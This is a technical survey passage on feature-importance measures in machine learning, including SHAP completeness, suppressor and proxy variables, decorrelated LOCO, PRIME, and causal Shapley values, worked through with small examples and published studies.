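Bhattacharjee and colleagues investigated whether a researcher can safely discard a feature with a small mean absolute SHAP value. They considered marginal averaging and asked whether the feature affects the model's output, not the target. They call the property they want soundness, but in this report's terminology it is completeness, because it concerns what a score of zero implies.

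Their counterexample has two features whose possible values form a ring in the plane. The SHAP value of the first feature is zero at every point of the ring, although the function depends on that feature there. They divided the plane into cells and used linear programming to find a function for which the feature's SHAP values are zero in every cell on the ring. Predictions outside the ring were free to vary, so they could be chosen to offset the feature's effect on the ring.

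A smaller example shows the same effect. Let $X_2$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $X_2 = 0$, then $X_1$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and if $X_2 = 1$, then $X_1 = 0$. The target is $Y = X_1 + e$. Consider the model

$$f(x) = x_1 - 4x_1x_2.$$

The product $x_1x_2$ is zero in every case that can occur, so the model predicts $x_1$ in all of these cases and is optimal. But marginal averaging also evaluates the model at impossible combinations such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$, where it predicts $-3$. For the case $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the predictions are as follows.

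- With neither feature known, the average prediction is 0.
- With only $x_1$ known, it is the average of 1 and $-3$, which is $-1$.
- With only $x_2$ known, it is 0, because positive and negative values of $X_1$ cancel.
- With both known, it is 1.

The SHAP value of $X_1$ is the average of its two contributions, $-1 - 0$ and $1 - 0$, which is zero. It is also zero when $x_1 = 0$ and, by symmetry, when $x_1 = -1$. $X_1$ therefore has a mean absolute SHAP value of zero, even though it determines the expected target. $X_2$ gets all the credit, with a score of 0.5, although it is null because $X_1$ determines it.

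Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the SHAP values are zero on the extended support, which is the set of all combinations of values that the features can take separately. Their general proof uses the theory of Lie algebras, but the case of two features needs only a few lines.

1. If the SHAP value of $X_1$ is zero at $(x_1, x_2)$, its two contributions sum to zero, so $f(x_1, x_2) = f_2(x_2) - f_1(x_1) + f_\emptyset$. Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the averaged predictions when only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ is known, and $f_\emptyset$ is the average prediction.
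2. Suppose that this holds at every combination. For a fixed $x_1$, average both sides over $X_2$. The left side becomes $f_1(x_1)$, and the right side becomes a constant minus $f_1(x_1)$.
3. Hence $f_1(x_1)$ is the same for every $x_1$, and by the equation in step 1, $f$ depends only on $x_2$.

Step 2 combines a fixed $x_1$ with every possible $x_2$, including combinations that don't occur in the data. In the example above, the equation fails at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$, where the SHAP value of $X_1$ is $-2$.

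Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data independently, compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, and average their absolute values. This raises the score of $X_1$ in the example from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a version of the result for KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for approximating SHAP values. It holds, up to an error term for finite samples, even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

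The guarantee is much weaker for scores that are small but not zero. If a model's predictions lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's score on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that doesn't use the feature has a mean squared difference from the model below $p^2\varepsilon$. With the 12 bicycle features, the bound is $144\varepsilon$. A constant prediction already achieves a difference of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0017. The bound holds for shuffled data, and the difference on real days could be larger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for discarding features, but offer the shuffling step to researchers who already use SHAP to do so.

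The exact result implies that if the model is the optimal predictor under squared loss and a feature scores zero after shuffling, the feature does not change the expected target once the others are known. If the noise is additive, the feature is also null. This inference holds even when some combinations of feature values are impossible, but in that case a null feature can also have a non-zero score. In the small example, $X_2$ is null and still scores 0.5 after shuffling.

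## Whether conditional independence is the right standard

Several measures give a non-zero score to a null feature, such as $X_2$ in PROXY. This is a mistake only if a feature should score zero whenever it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features. Some researchers want this. Others want a zero score for features that are not associated with the outcome on their own, scores that ignore correlation between features, or credit shared among correlated features.

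### Zero exactly for null features

Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend the "minimal axiom", under which a score is zero if and only if the feature is null. Their main argument is that researchers can combine any measure that satisfies this axiom with tests of conditional independence, whatever values it gives to the non-null features. Many such tests exist, and some limit the rate of false discoveries. Without them, researchers often report the highest-ranked features as findings, with no control over how many are false. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no tests designed for functional independence. They also cite real examples from Tansey and colleagues in which the features selected by statistical tests agreed poorly with heuristic importance rankings.

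The axiom fits best when someone must decide whether to take another measurement. *cc-Shapley* describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake (say, in grams), with mean 60 and standard deviation 25. $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise with standard deviation 10. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes. Suppose that the reading is 129, halfway between the averages for patients with and without the disease. If the doctor knows nothing about breakfast, the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. If the patient ate 10 grams of carbohydrates, it is 99.8%, and if the patient ate 110 grams, it is below 0.01%. The doctor should clearly ask about breakfast, and a measure that satisfies the axiom gives this feature a non-zero score.

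However, whether a feature is null depends on which other features are in the dataset. In PROXY, $X_2$ is null only because someone also recorded $X_1$. In the bicycle data, the season is null because the number of days since the start of 2011 determines it, but few people would conclude that the season doesn't matter for bicycle rentals. In TWO-BLOCK, the axiom requires both features to have zero importance, although together they carry all the information about the target.

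Calling the axiom "minimal" also understates its strength, because it rules out LOCI and conditional SAGE. Reyero Lobo and colleagues appeal to a consensus that importance should reflect predictive power, and quote Covert and colleagues, who call features important if their absence degrades the model's performance. This definition does not specify which other features are present. Covert and colleagues average over all possible sets of other features, and the resulting measure violates the axiom. The consensus therefore supports tying importance to prediction, but not the axiom's interpretation of zero importance.

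### No importance without association

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are associated with the target. This is soundness for marginal dependence, and it allows a feature that scores zero to be associated with the target too. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already argued that a feature needs such an association to count as important.

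*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the argument with the task of predicting a signal $z$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, from two features. The first is the signal plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$. On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $z$, but the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly. The two features have equally large weights in this model, so $x_2$ looks as important as $x_1$.

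In a more general version, the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, Wilming and colleagues' formulas give a permutation importance of 1.91 for $x_1$ and 0.51 for $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues argue that such scores mislead people who use them for common purposes. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model adjusts blood pressure for age, so age is a suppressor. A doctor who sees a high score for age may reject a sound model, and a researcher may waste money investigating age as a risk factor. A high score for gender also doesn't prove that a model favours one gender, because the model may use gender only to remove gender's influence from other features. In the noise example, the prediction $x_1 - x_2$ is statistically independent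 of $x_2$, so Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" the feature at all.

These are good reasons not to interpret a high score as evidence of association. But Haufe and colleagues consider the association property necessary for every purpose they discuss, including diagnosing models and making scientific discoveries. An engineer who diagnoses the model $x_1 - x_2$ needs to know that it relies on the second sensor, because the model's predictions will be wrong if that sensor fails. One of the discoveries Haufe and colleagues hope for is that a complex interaction of several unknown genetic factors causes a disease. INTERACTION is a simple case of this kind, and the association property would require a score of zero for both features.

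Martin and Haufe accept in *cc-Shapley* that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their example is the product of two independent variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The example fails as printed, because learning that one variable is 1 raises the expected product from $1/4$ to $1/2$, so each variable is informative on its own. It works if the values are $-1$ and $+1$, as in INTERACTION.

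### Why no score can meet both standards

The minimal axiom and the association property conflict in SUPPRESSOR, where the axiom requires a non-zero score for $X_2$ and the property requires zero. In PROXY, a score of zero for $X_2$ satisfies both, but it does not show that $X_2$ is associated with the target.

One compromise is a score that is non-zero only when a feature is both marginally and conditionally dependent on the target, such as the smaller of LOCI and LOCO. This score is 0.64 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$ in PROXY, and 0.41 and 0 in SUPPRESSOR. The score for $X_2$ is 0 in PROXY because its LOCO is 0, and in SUPPRESSOR because its LOCI is 0. The score is also 0 for every feature in INTERACTION and TWO-BLOCK. Reporting LOCI and LOCO separately avoids this loss of information.

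### Experiments with suppressors

Much of the experimental work on suppressors uses XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which a T-shaped or L-shaped figure on a noisy background determines the class. In some versions, the researchers smooth the background so that neighbouring pixels are correlated. A model can then use pixels outside the figure to estimate and subtract the noise inside it. The benchmark counts only the figure's pixels as important. Under the minimal axiom, many background pixels would be important too, so some of the attributions that the benchmark counts as errors would be correct by that definition.

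Suppression requires dependence between features, so whitening the data might prevent it. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested four kinds of whitening and a related method, partial regression. Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that the others do not predict. They used four image tasks with 10,000 images each, three types of model with at least 80% accuracy, and 16 methods that assign importance to pixels. Correlated backgrounds lowered precision, the share of the figure's pixels that a method ranked highest. Three kinds of whitening restored average precision almost to its level with uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied greatly between methods and models. Partial regression and the fourth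 kind of whitening helped less.

Their mathematical analysis of the two-feature example favours partial regression instead, as the only one of the five transformations that gives the suppressor a weight of zero. They expect this result to fail with more features, but for the best linear predictor it holds in any number of dimensions. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features, which we assume is invertible, and let $r_j$ be the part of $X_j$ that the other features do not linearly predict. If we measure every feature from its mean, then

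$$\sum_j \beta_j X_j = \sum_j (\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y)\,r_j.$$

The weight of $r_j$ is zero exactly when $X_j$ is uncorrelated with the target. Partial regression therefore turns the model's coefficients into measures of marginal association. In SUPPRESSOR, the new weights are 1 and 0. In PROXY, they are 1.56 and 0.94, so the null feature now has a large weight.

Even in SUPPRESSOR, the transformed model still depends on $X_2$, because $r_1 = X_1 - 0.6X_2$. The transformation only moves the suppressor inside another feature. The weaker results of partial regression on images probably have other causes, such as nonlinear tasks and smoothing so strong that the other pixels predict each pixel almost perfectly.

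In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose PatternLocal, which approximates a model near one case by a linear function, then scores each feature by its covariance with that function's output. They tested it on three features, $s_1 + d$, $s_2 - d$ and $d$, where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent normal variables and the target is the sign of $s_1s_2$. On 2,500 cases, three common methods, including KernelSHAP, gave the suppressor $d$ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

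But the other two features are also marginally independent of the target. $s_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the values of $s_1$ and $d$, so $s_1 + d$ gives no information about the sign of the product. The same argument applies to $s_2 - d$. The association property therefore requires zero importance for all three features, and PatternLocal violates it by giving importance to the first two.

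The benchmark itself has this inconsistency. In one of its tasks, the class depends on whether the two figures have the same sign. If the four sign combinations are equally common, no single pixel is associated with the class, but the benchmark still counts the figures' pixels as important. Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on 40,000 larger images. This is evidence that it locates the figures well, but not that it satisfies the association property.

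Suppressors also occur in medical records. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) study models that add up a separate curve for each feature. People like these models because they can inspect the curves, but a curve that isn't flat may belong to a suppressor. They propose fitting each curve to the target separately. In data on hospital deaths, they found one feature that predicted death on its own but that the full model did not use, like $X_2$ in PROXY. Another was a suppressor, like $X_2$ in SUPPRESSOR. A third was somewhat informative on its own, but the full model used it in the opposite direction.

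Some methods for images appear to meet neither standard. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second version, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. They trained 25 networks on each version and measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat.

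Networks trained on the first version scored 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they clearly relied on it. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test images. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for every group of networks, even those trained without watermarks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance of the watermark area, while the training data explained at most 3%. High importance scores from these methods are therefore poor evidence that a feature has any relation to the target. The result does not directly apply to PFI or LOCO, which compare predictions with the true target over many cases.

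### Importance that ignores correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that, because redundancy lowers LOCO, a reader may conclude that the target does not depend on a feature whose coefficient is large. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, propose three axioms:

- The score is zero if and only if the conditional mean $m(x)$ does not depend on $x_j$.
- The score does not depend on the relation between $X_j$ and the other features.
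- If $m$ is linear, the score is the squared coefficient $\beta_j^2$.

Decorrelated LOCO, from their earlier paper *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), satisfies all three. It is the LOCO that $X_j$ would have if it were independent of the other features and $m$ stayed the same, divided by the variance of $X_j$:

$$\mathrm{dLOCO}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(m(X') \mid X_{-j})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}.$$

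In $X'$, an independent draw replaces $X_j$, as in permutation importance. Bénard and colleagues split PFI into three components, one of which is the numerator. Decorrelated LOCO gives $X_1$ a score of 1 in both PROXY and SUPPRESSOR, and gives $X_2$ a score of 0 in PROXY and 0.36 in SUPPRESSOR. Dividing by the variance makes the score depend on the unit of measurement. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would divide the score for temperature by 3.24, so the data scientist should standardise the features before ranking them.

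Like PFI, decorrelated LOCO depends on predictions for combinations of values that may never occur. In TWO-BLOCK, the score of the null feature $X_1$ ranges from 0 to 0.23 across the four optimal rules. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact duplicates, the population does not determine the score, because $X_1$ should score 1 if $Y = X_1 + e$ and 0 if $Y = X_2 + e$, but both models produce the same data. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this and think it is better to say that the importance of $X_1$ cannot be determined than to report a LOCO of zero.

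They also criticise Shapley scores with an example in which $Y = \gamma(X_2 + \dots + X_d) + e$ and all $d$ features are identical, with variance 1. They give the score of $X_1$ as $\gamma^2d^2$, which is too high, because the explained variance is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$ and an equal share of it is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$. They are still right that $X_1$ gets credit although it does not appear in the equation. But since the features are identical, one could equally well write the equation with $X_1$ in it.

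Near-duplicates make the score difficult to estimate, even when the true model is linear. With two standardised features of correlation $\rho$, noise variance 1 and $n$ cases, the estimated squared coefficient of a null feature averages about

$$\frac{1}{n(1-\rho^2)}.$$

For 1,000 cases, this is 0.002 at a correlation of 0.6, 0.05 at 0.99 and 0.5 at 0.999. Extrapolation is a further problem for flexible models. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the target is $5W$ plus noise, and another feature is $3W^2$ plus noise. If $W$ is drawn independently of this other feature, most of the resulting pairs lie far from the data. The true score of $W$ is 25, but the estimates from 1,000 cases were far too low.

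Decorrelated LOCO is also more sensitive than LOCO to errors in the estimated $m$. Halving the error cuts the resulting bias in LOCO to about a quarter, but only halves the bias in decorrelated LOCO. A correction exists in theory, but it requires estimates of the features' density, which are least reliable when correlation is strong and the measure would be most useful. Verdinelli and Wasserman call removing correlation a "Faustian bargain". They recommend ordinary LOCO divided by the average variance of $X_j$ given the other features, which uses only combinations of feature values that occur.

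### Credit for correlated features

Two further proposals divide credit among correlated features, but they treat null features differently. Disentangled Feature Importance, by Du and colleagues, first transforms the features into independent variables, then measures the importance of each new variable and passes it back to the original features. For a linear model with standardised, jointly normal features, the result is a decomposition that Genizi published in 1993. If $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root of the correlation matrix, the score of $X_l$ is

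$$\mathrm{DFI}_l = \sum_j \left(\Sigma^{1/2}\right)_{jl}^2 c_j^2, \qquad c_j = \left(\Sigma^{1/2}\beta\right)_j.$$

In PROXY, the new variables have importances $c_1^2 = 0.9$ and $c_2^2 = 0.1$. $X_1$ gets 90% of the first and 10% of the second, for a total of 0.82, and the null feature $X_2$ gets the remaining 0.18. In SUPPRESSOR, the scores are 0.52 and 0.12. These equal the Shapley scores, and the two methods always agree for two standardised, jointly normal features in a linear model. They can differ with more features. Du and colleagues' method avoids refitting the model on many subsets.

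Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this method inflates the scores of irrelevant features and leads to false discoveries. Du and colleagues agree that it is unsuitable for selecting features. They designed it to describe how predictive information is spread over correlated measurements, such as genes that are active together. For that purpose, a score of 0.18 for $X_2$ in PROXY is sensible, since $X_2$ carries some of the information. For more general data, the scores also depend on how the researcher chooses to make the features independent, so reports should state that choice.

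*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) proposes PRIME, a method meant to share credit among correlated features without giving any to null features. PRIME builds on proportional marginal effects, which Herin and colleagues developed by extending Feldman's unequal weighting of orders to nonlinear models. With two features that are not both null, the rule divides the explained variance in proportion to their LOCO scores. In PROXY and SUPPRESSOR, this gives the same scores as Feldman's weights.

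Cho and Joseph compare proportional marginal effects with Shapley scores using the function $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, where $X_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$ and $X_2$ is independent of both. $X_3$ gets 20% of the explained variance under the Shapley rule, but only 0.00005% under proportional marginal effects. But redundancy alone does not lower a feature's proportional marginal effect. Two features with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 get 1.99 each, while each has a LOCO score of about 0.02.

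PRIME first selects the features that seem to add information, then divides the explained variance among them and gives all others a score of zero. Cho and Joseph prove that keeping some unnecessary features does not change the population scores. The proof assumes that there is a single smallest set of features that determines the expected target. TWO-BLOCK violates this assumption because either feature alone is enough. Proportional marginal effects give each feature half of the explained variance there, or 0.125, although both are null. The minimal axiom requires both features to score zero in TWO-BLOCK, so no score whose values add up to the explained variance can satisfy it there.

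Near-duplicates can also make PRIME unstable. If the correlation in PROXY were 0.999, the true LOCO scores would be 0.002 and 0. Overestimating the LOCO score of $X_2$ by 0.002 would then give $X_2$ half the explained variance, unless the selection step had already removed it.

### Matching the standard to the question

The table below shows scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$ with optimal predictors and squared loss. PRIME normally reports shares of the explained variance, but the table shows them as amounts.

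| Score | PROXY | SUPPRESSOR | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.64, 0 | 0.64, 0.23 | How much accuracy is lost without this feature? |
| LOCI | 1, 0.36 | 0.41, 0 | How well does this feature predict the target alone? |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1, 0 | 1, 0.36 | How strongly does the expected target vary with this feature when the others stay fixed? |
| Disentangled importance | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.52, 0.12 | How is predictive information spread over correlated features? |
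| PRIME | 1, 0 | 0.47, 0.17 | How can we divide the explained variance among the features that add information? |

Suppose the doctor's two biomarkers behave like the features in PROXY. If she wants to know which to measure, conditional independence is the right standard, and she can drop $X_2$ once she has $X_1$. If she wants to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all, she should report both, but the minimal axiom would lead her to miss one. If the biomarkers behave like SUPPRESSOR, she should measure both but report only $X_1$ as associated with the disease.

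Her choice of standard also depends on whether the panel is final. If $X_1$ is expensive and other hospitals may not measure it, a LOCO of zero for $X_2$ is a poor guide to its value to them. Those hospitals need the LOCI of $X_2$, or what it adds to the tests they already perform.

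## What importance shows about causes

A doctor who wants to treat a disease, and not just detect it, needs to know what would happen if she changed a biomarker. The joint distribution of features and target often can't answer this. If the noise in PROXY is normal, three different mechanisms produce exactly the same population:

- $X_2$ causes $X_1$, and $X_1$ causes $Y$.
- $X_1$ causes both $X_2$ and $Y$.
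- $Y$ causes $X_1$, and $X_1$ causes $X_2$.

If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, raising $X_2$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 0.6 on average. Under the other two mechanisms, raising $X_2$ does not affect $Y$. LOCO is the same in all three cases, as is any other score that depends only on the population.

### Causal graphs and the Markov blanket

In a causal graph, arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and independent noise. The graph determines which variables can be associated. A path between two variables is a chain of arrows pointing in any direction, and it can make the two variables associated unless a variable along it blocks it. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of one of its effects. Any other variable along the path blocks it only if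 we know its value. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the values we know. Faithfulness is the assumption that there are no other independences.

The Markov blanket of the target consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. If faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes, the features in the blanket are exactly those that are not null (Pellet and Elisseeff, 2008, *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*). In the lung cancer example from *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018), the blanket contains smoking and genetics as causes, coughing and fatigue as effects, and allergy as another cause of coughing.

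Every feature $Z$ outside the blanket is null. To see why, suppose we know all the other features and follow any path from $Z$ to $Y$. The path can reach $Y$ in three ways.

- It arrives through a direct cause of $Y$. This cause is not a collider on the path, and we know its value, so it blocks the path.
- It arrives through a direct effect of $Y$ that is not a collider. This effect blocks the path for the same reason.
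- It arrives through a direct effect of $Y$ that is a collider. The variable just before it on the path is then another direct cause of that effect. It belongs to the blanket, so it is not $Z$, and because it is not a collider, it blocks the path.

This argument doesn't use faithfulness, so without hidden common causes, every non-null feature belongs to the blanket even if faithfulness fails. The converse, that every feature in the blanket is non-null, does need faithfulness and can fail without it. Suppose that in TWO-BLOCK $X_1$ causes both $X_2$ and $Y$. Then $X_1$ is the only direct cause of $Y$, but it is null because the block can also be inferred from $X_2$. The overlapping calendar features in the bicycle data can hide causes in the same way.

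A perfect LOCO analysis finds a mixture of the target's causes, its effects and other causes of those effects, but the scores don't distinguish between them. SUPPRESSOR violates faithfulness if $X_1$ and $X_2$ cause $Y$. But with normal noise, the same population also arises, without exact cancellation, if $X_2$ and $Y$ are independent causes of $X_1$. Someone who assumes faithfulness should prefer this explanation, in which neither feature affects $Y$.

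### A cause that scores zero, and other features that do not

Let $X$ affect $M$, and $M$ affect $Y$, with

$$M = X + u, \qquad Y = M + e,$$

where $X$ and $u$ are independent standard normal variables. Raising $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1. But once $M$ is known, $X$ adds nothing, so its LOCO is 0. A drug that prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure would look useless in a model that includes blood pressure. If the researcher leaves $M$ out, the LOCO of $X$ rises to 1. Raskutti and colleagues use a version without noise, in which $M = X$ and $Y = M$. In that version $M$ is null too, so both causes would score zero.

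Common effects produce the opposite error. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent standard normal variables, and let $C = X + Y$. A model with both features can predict $Y$ exactly as $C - X$. Without $X$, the best prediction is $C/2$, with an expected squared loss of 0.5, so the LOCO of $X$ is 0.5. Yet $X$ neither causes $Y$ nor is associated with it. The LOCO of $C$ is 1, the whole variance of $Y$, but changing $C$ would not affect $Y$ either, because $C$ is an effect of $Y$.

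Hidden common causes can give both kinds of non-cause a positive score. Take the earlier example with $X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + u$ and $Y = X_3 + e$, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are null once $X_3$ is known. If nobody measured $X_3$, the LOCO of $X_2$ is $1/2$ and that of $X_1$ is $1/6$, although neither affects $Y$. $X_2$ carries information about $X_3$, and $X_1$ helps by removing noise from $X_2$. According to *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017), when common causes may be hidden, the Markov blanket includes every variable connected to the target by a path on which all intermediate variables are colliders. Such a path can be long, so a non-null feature may be far from the target in the causal graph. Pellet and Elisseeff, in *Finding Latent Causes in Causal Networks*, call the assumption of no hidden common causes "untestable, and often violated".

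### Randomisation

An experiment avoids the problem of hidden common causes by setting the feature from outside. In the graph, this removes all arrows into the feature. The resulting distribution of the target is written $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x))$. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature causally null if this distribution is the same for every $x$. They prove that, under three premises, causal nullity is equivalent to marginal independence. Let $Y^x$ be the value the target would take if someone set $X_j$ to $x$.

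- Exchangeability: $Y^x$ is independent of the value that $X_j$ actually takes. A lottery that assigns treatments ensures this.
- Consistency: in cases where $X_j = x$, the observed target is $Y^x$.
- Positivity: the experiment includes every value of $x$ that the researcher wants to compare.

The proof is one line:

$$P(Y \mid X_j = x) = P(Y^x \mid X_j = x) = P(Y^x) = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x)).$$

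The first equality follows from consistency and the second from exchangeability, while positivity ensures that the left side is defined. Therefore, under a strictly proper loss, a randomised feature has zero LOCI if and only if it is causally null.

The same is not true of LOCO. In the example with $C = X + Y$, all three premises would hold if a lottery had assigned $X$, but the LOCO of $X$ would still be 0.5. This happens because the model includes $C$, which $X$ affects. If the model's other features were all recorded before the lottery, the proof also works within each group of cases that share the same values of those features, so LOCO can be interpreted causally too.

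LOCO can then detect effects that LOCI does not. Suppose $X_1$ in INTERACTION is a randomised treatment and $X_2$ is a trait recorded before treatment. Switching $X_1$ from $-1$ to $+1$ raises the outcome by 2 for half the patients and lowers it by 2 for the other half. The treatment is causally null by the definition above, and its LOCI is 0, but its LOCO is 1.

Raskutti and colleagues apply these ideas to experiments that suppress single genes and measure how the others respond. Comparing the activity of gene $j$ with and without suppression of gene $g$ shows the total effect of $g$ on $j$. To isolate the direct effect, they compare cases in which all genes other than $j$ have the same activity, and argue that this removes confounding. But if $g$ and $j$ both regulate a third gene, comparing cases with the same activity in that gene links $g$ and $j$, just as $C$ linked $X$ and $Y$, and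 can indicate a direct effect that doesn't exist.

Without an experiment, a conditional score can be given the same causal interpretation only under strong assumptions. The target must not cause the feature, the two must have no hidden common causes, and the model must leave out any other variable that either of them affects. The data scientist could perhaps defend these assumptions for the season, but not for temperature in a model that also contains humidity and general weather.

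### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Three variants of Shapley values use causal knowledge to decide what happens when some features take known values. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, explain a model's prediction with the payoff

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\right].$$

The user must supply a partial causal order of the features, such as calendar before weather. For features that share a place in the order, the user must also state whether their association comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence.

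Jung and colleagues (2022) proposed do-Shapley values, which replace the model's prediction with the target itself:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\right].$$

They require the complete graph, including where any hidden common causes act. The effects must also be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observational distribution together determine them.

Martin and Haufe, in *cc-Shapley*, set the other features from outside but only observe the feature they are scoring. Its contribution to a set $S$ is

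$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\right].$$

This method also requires the full causal graph, with the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. Because the method treats one feature differently from the rest, the scores generally don't add up to the prediction.

The table shows the values for a single case in the chain and the common-effect example, with the optimal predictor as the model.

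| Feature | Does changing it affect $Y$? | LOCO | Causal Shapley | do-Shapley | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, $X$ | yes | 0 | $x/2$ | $x/2$ | $x/2$ |
| Chain, $M$ | yes | 1 | $m - x/2$ | $m - x/2$ | $m - x/2$ |
| Common effect, $X$ | no | 0.5 | $-x/2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Common effect, $C$ | no | 1 | $c - x/2$ | 0 | $3c/4 - x/2$ |

All three methods give the indirect cause $X$ in the chain a non-zero value. When the target is itself a cause, only do-Shapley gives zero to both features that cannot change $Y$. Causal Shapley values give $X$ a non-zero value because the output of the model $c - x$ depends on it. Martin and Haufe call a similar result for carbohydrates in the breakfast example false, but it is false only as a claim about diabetes, not as a claim about the model. cc-Shapley gives $C$ a non-zero value because $C$ is associated with $Y$, so a non-zero cc-Shapley value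 does not establish that a feature causes $Y$.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose that a feature $X$ with mean zero affects the prediction of a linear model in two ways, directly with coefficient $d$ and through another feature with coefficient $i$. Its total effect is $d + i$. When $X$ joins first, it contributes $(d + i)x$. When it joins after the other feature has a fixed value, only the direct effect remains, and it contributes $dx$. The causal Shapley value is the average,

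$$\left(d + \tfrac{i}{2}\right)x.$$

Let $M = X + u$ and $Y = X - 2M + e$. The direct effect of $X$ on $Y$ is $d = 1$ and the indirect effect through $M$ is $i = -2$, so raising $X$ by 1 lowers $Y$ by 1 on average. Yet the causal Shapley value of $X$ is zero in every case, so its mean absolute value is also zero, as is the do-Shapley value. Raskutti and colleagues describe this kind of cancellation in general terms but don't claim that it is common.

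Conversely, a feature with zero total effect can have a nonzero causal Shapley value. If $X_2$ affects $X_1$ in SUPPRESSOR and both affect $Y$, then $d = -0.6$ and $i = 0.6$, so the total effect of $X_2$ is zero, but its causal Shapley value is $-0.3x_2$. This contradicts a lemma by Raskutti and colleagues as printed, in which a zero total effect implies a zero value. Their proof needs the stronger premise that the feature contributes nothing to any set of other features.

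### What the experiments found

Heskes and colleagues trained a boosted tree model on the daily bicycle data and assumed a causal order in which the time trend came before the season and the season before the weather. Ordinary SHAP values with marginal averaging attributed the predictions mainly to temperature, while causal Shapley values attributed much more to the season. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. The marginal explanations for the two days were nearly the same. The causal explanations differed because 13°C is cool for October but warm for December. This shows how the causal order changes an explanation, but it is not evidence for the order, which the researchers supplied.

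do-Shapley was hard to use because each set of features needed its own formula and fitted models. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, instead train a single model of the whole graph and simulate every intervention with it. They also save time by recognising sets with equal payoffs. In the chain, for example, setting $X$ makes no difference once $M$ has a fixed value. With 100 features and 1,000 random orders, this shortcut and the storage of earlier results cut the calculation from 26 minutes to 21.

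In 30 simulated datasets with five features, flexible models of the graph recovered the true do-Shapley values well, whereas linear ones did poorly. A smaller simulation shows that ordinary SHAP values can miss indirect effects. Age affects education and seniority, education also affects seniority, and salary depends directly only on education and seniority. Each of the four variables is either low or high. Under the simulation's equations, changing age from low to high raises the probability of a high salary by 40 percentage points. With marginal averaging, however, age's SHAP value is zero because age doesn't appear in the formula for salary.

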